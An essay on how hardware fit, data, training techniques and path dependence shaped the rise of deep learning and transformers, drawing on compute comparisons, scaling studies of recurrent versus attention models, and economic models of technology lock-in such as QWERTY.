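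Steinkraus and colleagues write that dedicated hardware was expensive, unreliable and badly documented. One of them had worked with several such systems, including analogue chips and parallel computers. The hardware came without libraries, usually ran only a few algorithms, and was obsolete within a few years. Researchers could not share their results with anyone who didn't own the same machine. By contrast, anyone could buy a top graphics card in 2005 for $200–500.

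A special-purpose chip could quickly lose its speed advantage over CPUs. Suppose its designers aim for ten times the speed of the CPUs on sale when they begin, the design takes three years, and CPUs double in speed every 18 months. By the time the chip is finished, CPUs are four times as fast as they were, and the chip is only 2.5 times as fast as the new ones. Two years later, CPUs have caught up. Graphics cards avoided this because gamers paid for a new generation every year or two. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on the older GTX 285.

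In 1990, even a chip with a GPU's advantage over CPUs would have been much too slow to train AlexNet. Cireşan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At the lower rate, it grew about 25,000-fold between 1990 and 2012, so a research group with the same budget and equally suitable hardware in 1990 would have needed nearly 400 years to train AlexNet. Researchers could and did train smaller networks, but that estimate makes it hard to blame all of Hooker's "lost decades" on a poor match between neural networks and CPUs. In comparisons with a tuned CPU library, the better match made training large networks at most 70 times faster, while the gain from general progress in chips was hundreds of times larger.

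### How long the delay would have been

In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and other engineers at Intel challenged the large speed-ups claimed for GPUs. They tuned 14 highly parallel programs for both an Intel Core i7 960 CPU and the GTX 280, the same card that Raina's and Cireşan's groups had used. On average the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast.

Intel sells CPUs, so it had a reason to want a small gap between GPUs and CPUs, and the 14 programs it tested included tasks such as sorting that have little to do with neural networks. But researchers who publish a GPU program also have a reason to put less work into the CPU version. The hardware specifications support Intel at least in part. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) reported in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* that the best GPUs of the time had up to ten times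 the peak arithmetic speed of CPUs and somewhat more than ten times the memory bandwidth. By the roofline model, a 40-fold or 70-fold gain must therefore come partly from the CPU program running further below its hardware limit than the GPU program.

A speed-up can be converted into the time that ordinary progress in processors would have taken to provide it:

delay = log₂(speed-up) × doubling time

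The growth rates Cireşan's group gave in 2010 imply that computing power per euro doubled every 1 to 1.5 years. The last column of the table allows for slower progress, because by then CPUs were gaining speed mainly by adding cores, which programmers found harder to use.

| Speed-up from the GPU | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Intel's average on tuned code) | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
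| 10 (rough ratio of peak speeds) | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 40 (Cireşan and colleagues, 2010) | 5.3 years | 8.0 years | 10.6 years |
| 73 (Raina and colleagues' largest layer) | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 12.4 years |

The calculation assumes that researchers would have had the same budget, used the same program and been willing to wait as long for results, and that CPUs would have improved at the same rate if nobody had trained networks on GPUs. With a doubling time of 1.5 years, a result like AlexNet would then have arrived in about 2014 using Intel's figure, or 2021 using Raina's. A delay of two to five years seems most likely, because good programmers would have tuned the CPU code if it had been the only option.

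Several of the assumptions make the delay look too long. AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days to train. On a single CPU ten times slower, it would have taken about 110 days, which a determined group could have managed, and a company could have spread the work over many machines. Google was already doing this in 2012, when its engineers used a CPU cluster to train a modest-sized speech network in less than a tenth of the time it took on a GPU. For Google, the delay might have been close to zero.

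However, the Toronto group needed more than one training run, because they had to try many designs before finding one that worked. Few academics would have spent 110 days on each attempt at a method that most of the field distrusted. GPUs were also improving faster than CPUs, so the delay from using CPUs would probably have been longer for later, larger networks than for AlexNet.

### Data, techniques and benchmarks

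The order of events suggests that deep learning needed large datasets as well as GPUs. ImageNet had 1.2 million training photographs, 24 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. In 2010 and 2011, Cireşan's group used GPUs to set records on small collections of images, but most computer vision researchers did not switch to deep learning. The ImageNet contest had no deep network like AlexNet in those years, and systems built on hand-designed image features won. Researchers switched after a group used GPUs to train AlexNet on ImageNet in 2012.

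Krizhevsky and colleagues also used a better activation function, the rule that turns a unit's inputs into its output. Older networks mostly used smooth curves that flatten out at both ends, which slows learning. AlexNet used the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times as fast as one with the older function. By the same conversion as before, that speedup equals about four years of hardware progress, more than Intel's estimate of the whole GPU advantage. The gain for AlexNet may have been different because the test network was small.

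Another new technique, dropout, roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed. It switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each step, so that the network can't rely on a few of them and memorise the training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues accepted the longer training because the network overfitted badly without dropout. They therefore used some of the extra speed from the GPUs to make a large network generalise.

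We can't assign each of these causes a percentage of the credit. If deep learning needed fast chips, a large data set and a way to limit overfitting, removing any one of them would have prevented the 2012 result. But the conversion into years shows that one simple change to the algorithm could help as much as switching to a GPU, at least on tuned code.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson propose a different kind of cause for the rise of deep learning. After funding for AI collapsed in the 1980s, the American government pushed researchers towards benchmarks, which are shared data sets with an agreed measure of performance. Benchmarks let researchers compare very different methods without agreeing on a theory. The measure was usually predictive accuracy alone, so methods were not penalized for using a lot of computing power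 or being hard to explain. Koch and Peterson argue that this prepared the field for deep learning and later discouraged researchers from exploring much else.

Benchmarks explain well why the field switched so quickly. Researchers could see that an error rate of 15.3% was better than 26.2% without accepting Hinton's ideas about how the brain works. Benchmarks explain the timing less well, because AI researchers had already been using them for two decades. On MNIST, one of the most popular, support vector machines and other complicated methods had usually beaten plain neural networks. Under the same scoring rule, networks did better once researchers had enough computing power to make them large.

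### Which method won, and when

The most direct evidence that GPUs influenced the choice of method comes from 2005, seven years before AlexNet. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several algorithms for their graphics card and chose neural networks for their arithmetic intensity, the amount of computation per memory access. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest neighbours and boosting because these accessed memory too often.

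Their judgement about support vector machines was too pessimistic. A support vector machine separates two classes by finding the training examples closest to the boundary between them. In 2008 Catanzaro and colleagues trained support vector machines on a GeForce 8800 GTX GPU 9 to 35 times as fast as LIBSVM, a standard CPU program. As with neural networks, a better CPU program would probably have narrowed the gap. When the team used the trained models to classify new data, the GPU was 81 to 138 times as fast as LIBSVM but only 5 to 24 times as fast as the team's own CPU program. GPUs therefore helped support vector machines, the main rival of neural networks, by a fairly similar amount to neural networks themselves.

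Support vector machines had a different problem with large data sets. The usual kind compares training examples in pairs, and for ImageNet a full table of comparisons would have 1.4 trillion entries, or nearly 6 terabytes at four bytes each. Programs can calculate parts of the table as they need them, but the work still grows quickly with the number of examples. Linear versions avoid the table, but they depend on someone designing good image features by hand. AlexNet won by learning better features from the photographs, which linear support vector machines could not have done even on a faster chip.

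Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that decision trees would be much more widely used today if massively parallel chips did not exist, because trees gain less from them than deep networks do. That is plausible for some uses. But they also report that boosted trees still generally beat deep networks on tabular data, such as spreadsheets, even though GPUs are now widespread. They attribute trees' weakness on images and language to each branch testing only one feature at a time. So the type of data seems to be a better explanation than the type of chip for where each method wins.

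Neural networks also did well on CPUs. A convolutional network reached a record 0.40% error on MNIST in 2003, before anyone had trained one on a graphics card, and Google trained its improved speech and image models of 2012 on a CPU cluster. GPUs therefore probably affected when deep learning became dominant much more than whether it did. This conclusion would be weaker if a lack of GPUs would have delayed deep learning by closer to ten years than two, since another method would have had longer to improve and attract researchers.

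GPUs also strongly affected who made the breakthrough. In 2012 a company with thousands of servers could have trained a network like AlexNet on CPUs, but the three university researchers who built AlexNet needed GPUs.

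## Whether transformers won through parallel training or by learning more per operation

Transformers process a whole text at once, so they can use more of a chip's speed than recurrent networks can. They may also learn more from each operation, which would have helped them on any chip. Only the first advantage counts as hardware fit, and it is the only one a forecaster could have inferred from chip specifications in 2016.

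### The reasons given in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues gave reasons of both kinds. They compared layers by the amount of arithmetic, the number of sequential steps, and how far a signal has to travel between two positions in a text. In a recurrent layer, information from the first of 1,000 tokens has to pass through 999 updates of the state to reach the last one. An attention layer connects any two positions directly. Shorter paths make it easier for a network to learn how distant words relate, regardless of the hardware.

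Hardware did influence the attention formula. Two methods were already common for scoring how relevant one position is to another. Additive attention runs a small network on each pair of positions, while dot-product attention multiplies their vectors together. The two need similar amounts of arithmetic in theory, but Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. Additive attention had worked better with long vectors, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected was because large dot products made the network's learning signal vanish. They therefore divided each score by the square root of the vector's length.

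Their results compare translation quality, measured by BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations), with training cost.

| Model | German: BLEU | German: FLOPs | French: BLEU | French: FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
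| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates training FLOPs by multiplying chip time by an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so a lower figure could reflect better use of the chips or more learning per operation. Comparison with ConvS2S helps to separate the two, because a convolutional network can also process all positions in parallel. The small transformer, which trained for 12 hours on eight P100s, beat ConvS2S on German translation with about a third of the compute. On French, with eight times as much training data, the small transformer did worse than all three rivals, but it used only 2–3% as much compute as each of them.

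By a rough calculation, utilisation could explain the whole difference in training compute only if Google's LSTM system ran at about 4% of its chips' assumed speed. At that speed, it would have done about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the same as the small transformer. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token. The small transformer had 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, each on about 25,000 tokens in the original language and 25,000 in the translation. Each token passes through roughly half of the network, which gives about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 30% of the figure in the table.

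That seems low for translation, because sentences are short. If they average 25 tokens, a batch of 25,000 tokens holds 1,000 sentences, or 125 for each of eight chips. A recurrent network could then multiply its weights by 125 vectors at every step on each chip, compared with 16 in the earlier example of long texts. The transformer therefore probably did learn more per operation, though this estimate is too crude to show how much more.

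### Counting operations instead of hours

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the difference directly. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

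loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of training FLOPs, and 1.9 is an estimate of the prediction error that no model could avoid. The exponent α, which shows how quickly a family improves with compute, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 above it, 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute researchers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77 (an earlier version of the paper gave 91). The two exponents imply that this ratio grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.9.

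The study counts FLOPs rather than hours, so this gap does not reflect hardware fit in the narrow sense. An LSTM that left a chip 95% idle would get the same result as one that kept it busy. If LSTMs also ran at a fifth of the transformer's utilisation, a 77-fold gap in FLOPs would become a 385-fold gap in chip time.

Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without four later refinements, such as newer ways to encode token positions. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the faster improvement with scale seems to have come from the transformer itself rather than the later refinements.

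The 77-fold figure is an extrapolation, and even the largest networks in the experiment were smaller than the small transformer of 2017. The LSTM had a single layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size, but the researchers did not test deep LSTMs with modern components. They used texts of only 128 tokens and let the LSTM's training signal travel back only 32 tokens at a time. These limits may have hurt the LSTM's results, although such short texts also left little room for attention's advantage over long distances.

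The uncertainty grows the further the extrapolation goes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3,360 times from all the algorithmic progress they studied up to 2023, most of it from the transformer. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates between 485 and 35,860. They also found very little published work on how to scale up LSTMs, and say that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. Slow training may be one reason so few people did that work. If so, hardware affected this comparison despite the careful counting of FLOPs.

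*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, 7.2-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate came from a statistical model fitted to the published results of 231 language models, 103 of them transformers. Overall, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023.

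Much of the disagreement probably comes from the formula Ho and colleagues used. It assumes that the transformer cuts the avoidable part of the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. The gain therefore barely changes with scale, rising from 6.6 at 10²² FLOPs to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the transformer's real advantage grows with compute, as in Gundlach's experiments, the formula can only give an average. Ho and colleagues warned that their estimates don't account for this kind of dependence on scale. They also cite a comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, but that figure includes three years of other improvements.

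Both estimates suggest that the transformer would have beaten the LSTMs of its day without any advantage in utilisation, though by very different margins. If transformers had fit GPUs poorly and run at a fifth of the LSTM's utilisation, a 77-fold gain per FLOP would still have cut the chip time needed to a fifteenth of the LSTM's. A 7.2-fold gain would have cut it only to about 70%, and many researchers might not have bothered to switch.

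### Training recurrent networks in parallel

These comparisons use LSTMs much as they were before 2017. Danieli and colleagues tested how well recurrent networks could do with years of advances from the rest of the field and without the slow training. Their program, ParaRNN, treats the states h₁ to h_T as unknowns in a system of equations, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), and solves for them all at once.

The program begins by guessing each state as if the previous one were zero, which the chip can do for every position at the same time. It then calculates r_t, the amount by which each guess violates its equation, and J_t, a matrix that describes how a small change in one state would affect the next. The corrections δ_t to the guesses follow a linear rule:

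δ_t = J_t δ_{t−1} + r_t

Because the rule is linear, the chip can merge the steps in pairs, as it does for Mamba. For a text of 2,048 tokens, merging takes 11 rounds. The program repeats the whole correction three times, so it needs about 33 rounds where an ordinary program needs 2,048 steps. The calculation of how to adjust the weights is already linear, so the program merges its steps only once, in 11 rounds.

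Merging adds computation because it multiplies the J matrices together. If the state contains 1,024 numbers, each multiplication of two full matrices takes about a billion multiplications of individual numbers. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by letting each number in the state depend only on its own previous value or, in the LSTM, on a pair of values. Each merge then takes only a few thousand multiplications, but the ordinary layers in between have to mix the numbers.

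They trained the simplified LSTM and GRU at four sizes, alongside a transformer and Mamba2. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Transformer | LSTM | GRU | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7 billion | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

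The LSTM and the GRU were behind the transformer at the two smaller sizes and slightly ahead at the two larger ones. Gundlach's curves would predict the opposite. They put an LSTM nearly 300 times behind at roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter LSTM.

The most likely explanation is that the LSTMs were very different. Danieli and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 24 to 32 layers, replaced its attention with recurrent cells, and kept most of the rest of the design. Gundlach's LSTM had one layer and none of that structure. Much of the transformer's advantage per operation may therefore come from how it stacks its layers rather than from attention. Neither experiment isolates this effect, and Danieli's recurrent networks also had some Mamba components that the transformer lacked.

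Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of performance. At 2.9 billion parameters, the transformer had slightly worse perplexity than the recurrent networks but scored 37% on a set of elementary science questions, compared with their 26–27%. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent networks did at least as well as the transformer on the same questions.

The transformer was still faster to train. At 7 billion parameters, a training step took 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the GRU and 715 for the LSTM, so the transformer could have trained on 18–38% more text in the same time. The extra text would close a quarter to two-thirds of the difference in loss, according to a standard formula for how loss falls with more data. The recurrent networks would probably keep a small lead per hour of chip time, but not the large advantage that might persuade a company to switch.

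### Recurrent designs made for accelerators

Other researchers redesigned recurrent networks to train in parallel. One such design is the xLSTM, whose developers include Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the original LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTMs had a lower loss than the transformers for the same number of FLOPs at every scale they tested, a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

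They suggest this is because an xLSTM uses less arithmetic to relate positions to one another, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When each family used its compute in the best way, models of the same size had about the same loss regardless of family.

This saving depends on the length of the text (n tokens) and the width of the model (d numbers per token). In a standard transformer layer, comparing positions takes about n/(12d) times as much arithmetic as everything else, if the program skips the later tokens that a language model isn't allowed to see. At the study's usual 8,192 tokens, that ratio is about two-thirds for a model 1,024 numbers wide, but only a sixth for one 4,096 wide. The xLSTM's advantage should therefore shrink as models get wider, unless texts get longer too. The experiments fit the expected effect of length. As Beck and colleagues went from 2,048 to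 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget got smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. Their transformer followed the 2023 design of Meta's Llama 2, and newer transformers with compressed caches or mixtures of experts would be harder to beat. The study measured how well the models predict web text, which may not show whether they can find a particular detail in a long document.

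Mamba2 did even better in the comparison by Danieli and colleagues, beating the transformer at all four sizes. Its lead in loss grew from 0.03 to 0.10. However, its training steps took about 47% longer than the transformer's at 2.9 billion parameters. Danieli and colleagues say Mamba2's updates are linear out of necessity rather than choice.

The success of Mamba and the xLSTM shows that recurrence can compete with attention per FLOP. It is weaker evidence about what the field may have missed because of hardware, since both designs restrict recurrence to suit the chips. Unrestricted recurrent networks might have done better still if researchers had worked on them as much, or they might have been impossible to train well at this size.

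### Models that use both

Many developers now combine attention with recurrent layers. The table is based on layer counts from Raschka's *Hybrid attention* and *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It leaves out layers that are neither attention nor recurrent.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Alibaba | 45 | 15 |
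| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 69 | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | 23 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 40 | 8 |

Hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers, are no longer confined to small experiments. Ling 2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses seven recurrent layers for each attention layer. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* names IBM's Granite 4 as another hybrid. Kimi K3, also a hybrid, had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it in July 2026.

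The main reason to add recurrent layers is that they need no growing cache, so the finished model is cheaper to run. The reason to keep some attention layers is close to Vaswani and colleagues' argument about path length. A recurrent layer has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state and may discard a detail that later matters, whereas an attention layer can look that detail up. These models suggest that recurrence can't easily replace attention, but that a network needs attention in only a minority of its layers.

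It is hard to say how much the mixture improves or reduces quality. In the developers' report, *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on both short and long texts. Qwen3-Next did worse than Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3 32B, but Marie (2026) points out in *Qwen3.5* that Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Moonshot says that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure also includes gains from sparser experts and better data.

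MiniMax, by contrast, moved from a hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, to a successor, M2, that uses full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but larger ones were clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to connect several separate facts. MiniMax also tried layers that attend only to recent tokens, and Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that it rejected those too.

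The way MiniMax ran some of these tests may have put the hybrids at a disadvantage. The company converted a model already trained with full attention into a hybrid, according to tscholak's *MiniMax M2*. The model had learned to rely on particular attention heads to retrieve information from far back in the text, and MiniMax tried to keep those heads but couldn't reliably identify them all. A hybrid trained from scratch might learn to route such information through the attention layers it has, which could explain why Moonshot and Alibaba had more success.

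MiniMax's next model, M3, used sparse attention instead of recurrence to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, combines the two approaches by keeping K3's 69 recurrent layers and using sparse attention in the other 24. Whether such a model still counts as a transformer depends partly on how the term is defined, but it matters for a public wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush.

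### Predicting from small experiments

Gundlach found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with the amount of compute, which makes it a scale-dependent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, argues that growing compute makes such methods easier to discover. A new method usually has to compete with an old one that researchers have spent years tuning. If its advantage is small, a poorly tuned first attempt will lose. As compute budgets grow, the advantage becomes too large for bad tuning to hide. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a terrible implementation that year would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-tuned one.

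If this is right, a forecaster can use the growth of computing power to judge when a method with a good scaling exponent would stand out. But the forecaster still has to know that the method exists and how it scales, and can't learn either from chip specifications.

Small experiments can easily miss such a method. If a new design tied with the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but gained on it as fast as the transformer gained on the LSTM, it would be about 13 times as efficient at 10²² FLOPs and 170 times as efficient at 10²⁶. A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁸ would have no reason to continue. Danieli's LSTM is a milder case, since anyone who had stopped at 400 million parameters would have concluded that the transformer was better.

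Small experiments can also make a method look better than it would at larger scale. MiniMax's hybrids looked as good as full attention until the company scaled them up. Forethought cites another example, in which filtering poor text out of training data improves small models but eventually makes large ones worse. A tie at small scale is therefore weak evidence about which method is better at large scale.

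Researchers can do better by training at several sizes and comparing the slopes, as Gundlach and Beck did. The slopes are still uncertain, even for widely used methods such as mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute.

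If algorithmic efficiency depends on the amount of compute, forecasts of progress per dollar can't treat it as a separate factor, because slower growth in hardware would slow algorithmic progress too. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute budgets grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if budgets had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Nearly all of the gain at that fixed budget came from the switch to the transformer.

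The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm but are each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Because the algorithm never changes, the 63% trend is not evidence that new algorithms will keep appearing.

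Hardware fit can still affect which methods researchers discover, because a method with a twentieth of its rival's utilisation gets only a twentieth of the compute on the same budget. If its advantage grows with compute as the transformer's did, that advantage will look 2.3 times smaller than it would at full scale. A reduction of that size could easily hide a twofold gain, though it would hardly have mattered for a 77-fold one.

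## What path dependence does to a forecast

A method that does slightly worse in early tests may attract fewer users, less tuning and less hardware that suits it, and so fall further behind. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. If researchers' choice of method works this way, even a forecaster who knows all the candidates well may be unable to tell which will become dominant.

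### Arthur's model

The standard model of path dependence comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Every user makes the chosen technology more valuable to later ones, for example by helping to improve it. Economists call this increasing returns.

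Suppose that people value their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and that every earlier user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If A has n_A users and B has n_B, a newcomer who prefers B compares:

value of A = 8 + 0.1 × n_A

value of B = 10 + 0.1 × n_B

Once A leads by more than 20 users, it is worth more than B even to people who prefer B, so they choose A too, and each choice increases its lead. This is lock-in, and B can win in the same way.

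Until then everyone follows their own preference, so each choice is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If the two technologies start level, it takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 choices for one to get 21 ahead. If one technology leads by d, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42, and lock-in takes an average of 441 − d² more choices.

| Current lead | Chance that the leader wins | Average number of choices until lock-in |
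|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |
| 21 | 100% | 0 |

The timing is uncertain too. About a tenth of such markets lock in within 115 choices, and another tenth take more than 900.

If earlier users did not make a technology more valuable to later ones, a forecaster could predict from the start that A and B would each end up with about half the users, but could never predict the next person's choice better than a coin toss. With increasing returns, where earlier users do add value, nobody can predict the winner at the start, but after lock-in every later choice can be predicted with certainty. Path dependence therefore makes forecasts worse before lock-in and better after it, until something ends the lock-in.

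A much better newcomer can end lock-in. If A has 1,000 users, it is worth 110 to someone who likes it, so a rival with no users would have to be worth more than 110 from the start. If A had stopped improving after 200 users, it would be worth only 30 and much easier to displace. An earlier version of the paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), notes that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off. It also explains why small subsidies work only before lock-in. Once A leads by 1,000 users, someone who prefers B would need a payment of at least 98 to choose it.

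### When a small advantage decides the winner

Arthur's result depends on an even split between the two kinds of user. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives a formula for unequal shares. A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of newcomers prefer it, and 98.5% of the time if 55% do. A small but lasting advantage can therefore make the winner fairly predictable, even in a market that locks in.

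This helps explain how Hooker and Shazeer can both accept that hardware matters and still disagree about forecasting. If chips give a small, steady advantage to methods built on matrix multiplication, a forecaster can expect those methods to win. When two competing methods both multiply matrices efficiently, the situation is closer to Arthur's even split, and luck matters much more.

Luck also matters more when increasing returns are stronger. If each user adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 is enough for lock-in, which takes an average of only 121 choices. With 55% of newcomers preferring A, B now wins about 10% of the time instead of 1.5%. In simulations for the thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the economist Robin Cowan also found that stronger learning effects made markets lock in sooner, and more often to an inferior technology.

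### Keyboards, reactors and video recorders

The best-known historical example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no type bars to jam and used a more sensible layout. One had a middle row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

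Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY from the start. Typists needed machines with the layout they had learned, so QWERTY became more useful to employers as more people learned it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

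QWERTY succeeded early partly because it suited the hardware. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often *A Tale of Two Cities* contains two letters in a row whose type bars sat side by side in an 1896 Remington and so were likely to jam. With QWERTY this happens about once every 860 words. On the same machine, it would have happened every 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard and every 27 with the later Dvorak layout. Hardware fit may have given QWERTY its lead, and lock-in then kept it in use on machines that no longer needed it.

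Economists disagree about whether this did any harm. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. The ergonomic studies they cited put its speed advantage at about 2–6%. If retraining took 100 hours and made a typist 5% faster, the typist would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time typing, to make up the lost time. Few employers would pay for the retraining, especially if the typist might leave.

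Cowan's example is nuclear power. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate the world market despite what Cowan's thesis calls mounting evidence that they are inferior. In a 1990 article, Cowan attributed this largely to the US Navy, which had developed them so heavily for submarines that they had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. The Navy's role resembles that of the gamers who bought early GPUs, since both paid for a technology for their own purposes and gave it a lead in another use. The other reactor designs never got as much operating experience, so it is hard to know how good they would have become.

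A head start isn't always enough to make a technology dominant. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, attribute this mainly to the larger VHS cassette, which allowed longer recordings. They argue that the two formats were otherwise nearly identical, although the case is often cited as a victory for the worse technology.

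### Could anyone have avoided the loss?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, according to whether the outcome was worse than an alternative and whether anyone could have done better.

| Degree | What early events led to | Avoidable loss? |
|---|---|---|
| First | An outcome as good as any other | No loss |
| Second | A worse outcome, but nobody could have known that when choosing | No |
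| Third | A worse outcome, although someone knew or could have known of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it | Yes |

The worked example shows first-degree path dependence, because A and B are equally good overall. Arthur also gives an example in which the market locks in to the worse technology. A is worth 10 to its first user and B is worth 4, but B improves faster with each user and would overtake A at about 30 users. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B.

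Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this depends on what people know. If everyone knew these values and expected more than 30 users, they could all choose B from the start. If only a few people knew, one of them could buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it, and profit from the later ones. If nobody knew, the loss was unavoidable and the path dependence was only second-degree. They conclude that third-degree path dependence requires quite restrictive conditions.

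Their reply is less convincing for machine learning methods, because researchers publish many of the best ones, so a company that paid others to adopt a new architecture would find it hard to charge later users. However, a large company can develop a method privately and profit from better or cheaper models. An unusual method that one company could afford to develop and would clearly profit from is therefore unlikely to stay neglected for long. Lock-in should last longer when a method needs work from many groups before it becomes profitable, or when nobody knows how good it would be.

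Hooker's argument doesn't depend on third-degree path dependence. A good idea can lose a hardware lottery even if everyone made sensible choices with the information they had. Such a loss would still affect which method a forecaster should expect to become dominant, but there might be no mistake for anyone to correct.

### Increasing returns in machine learning

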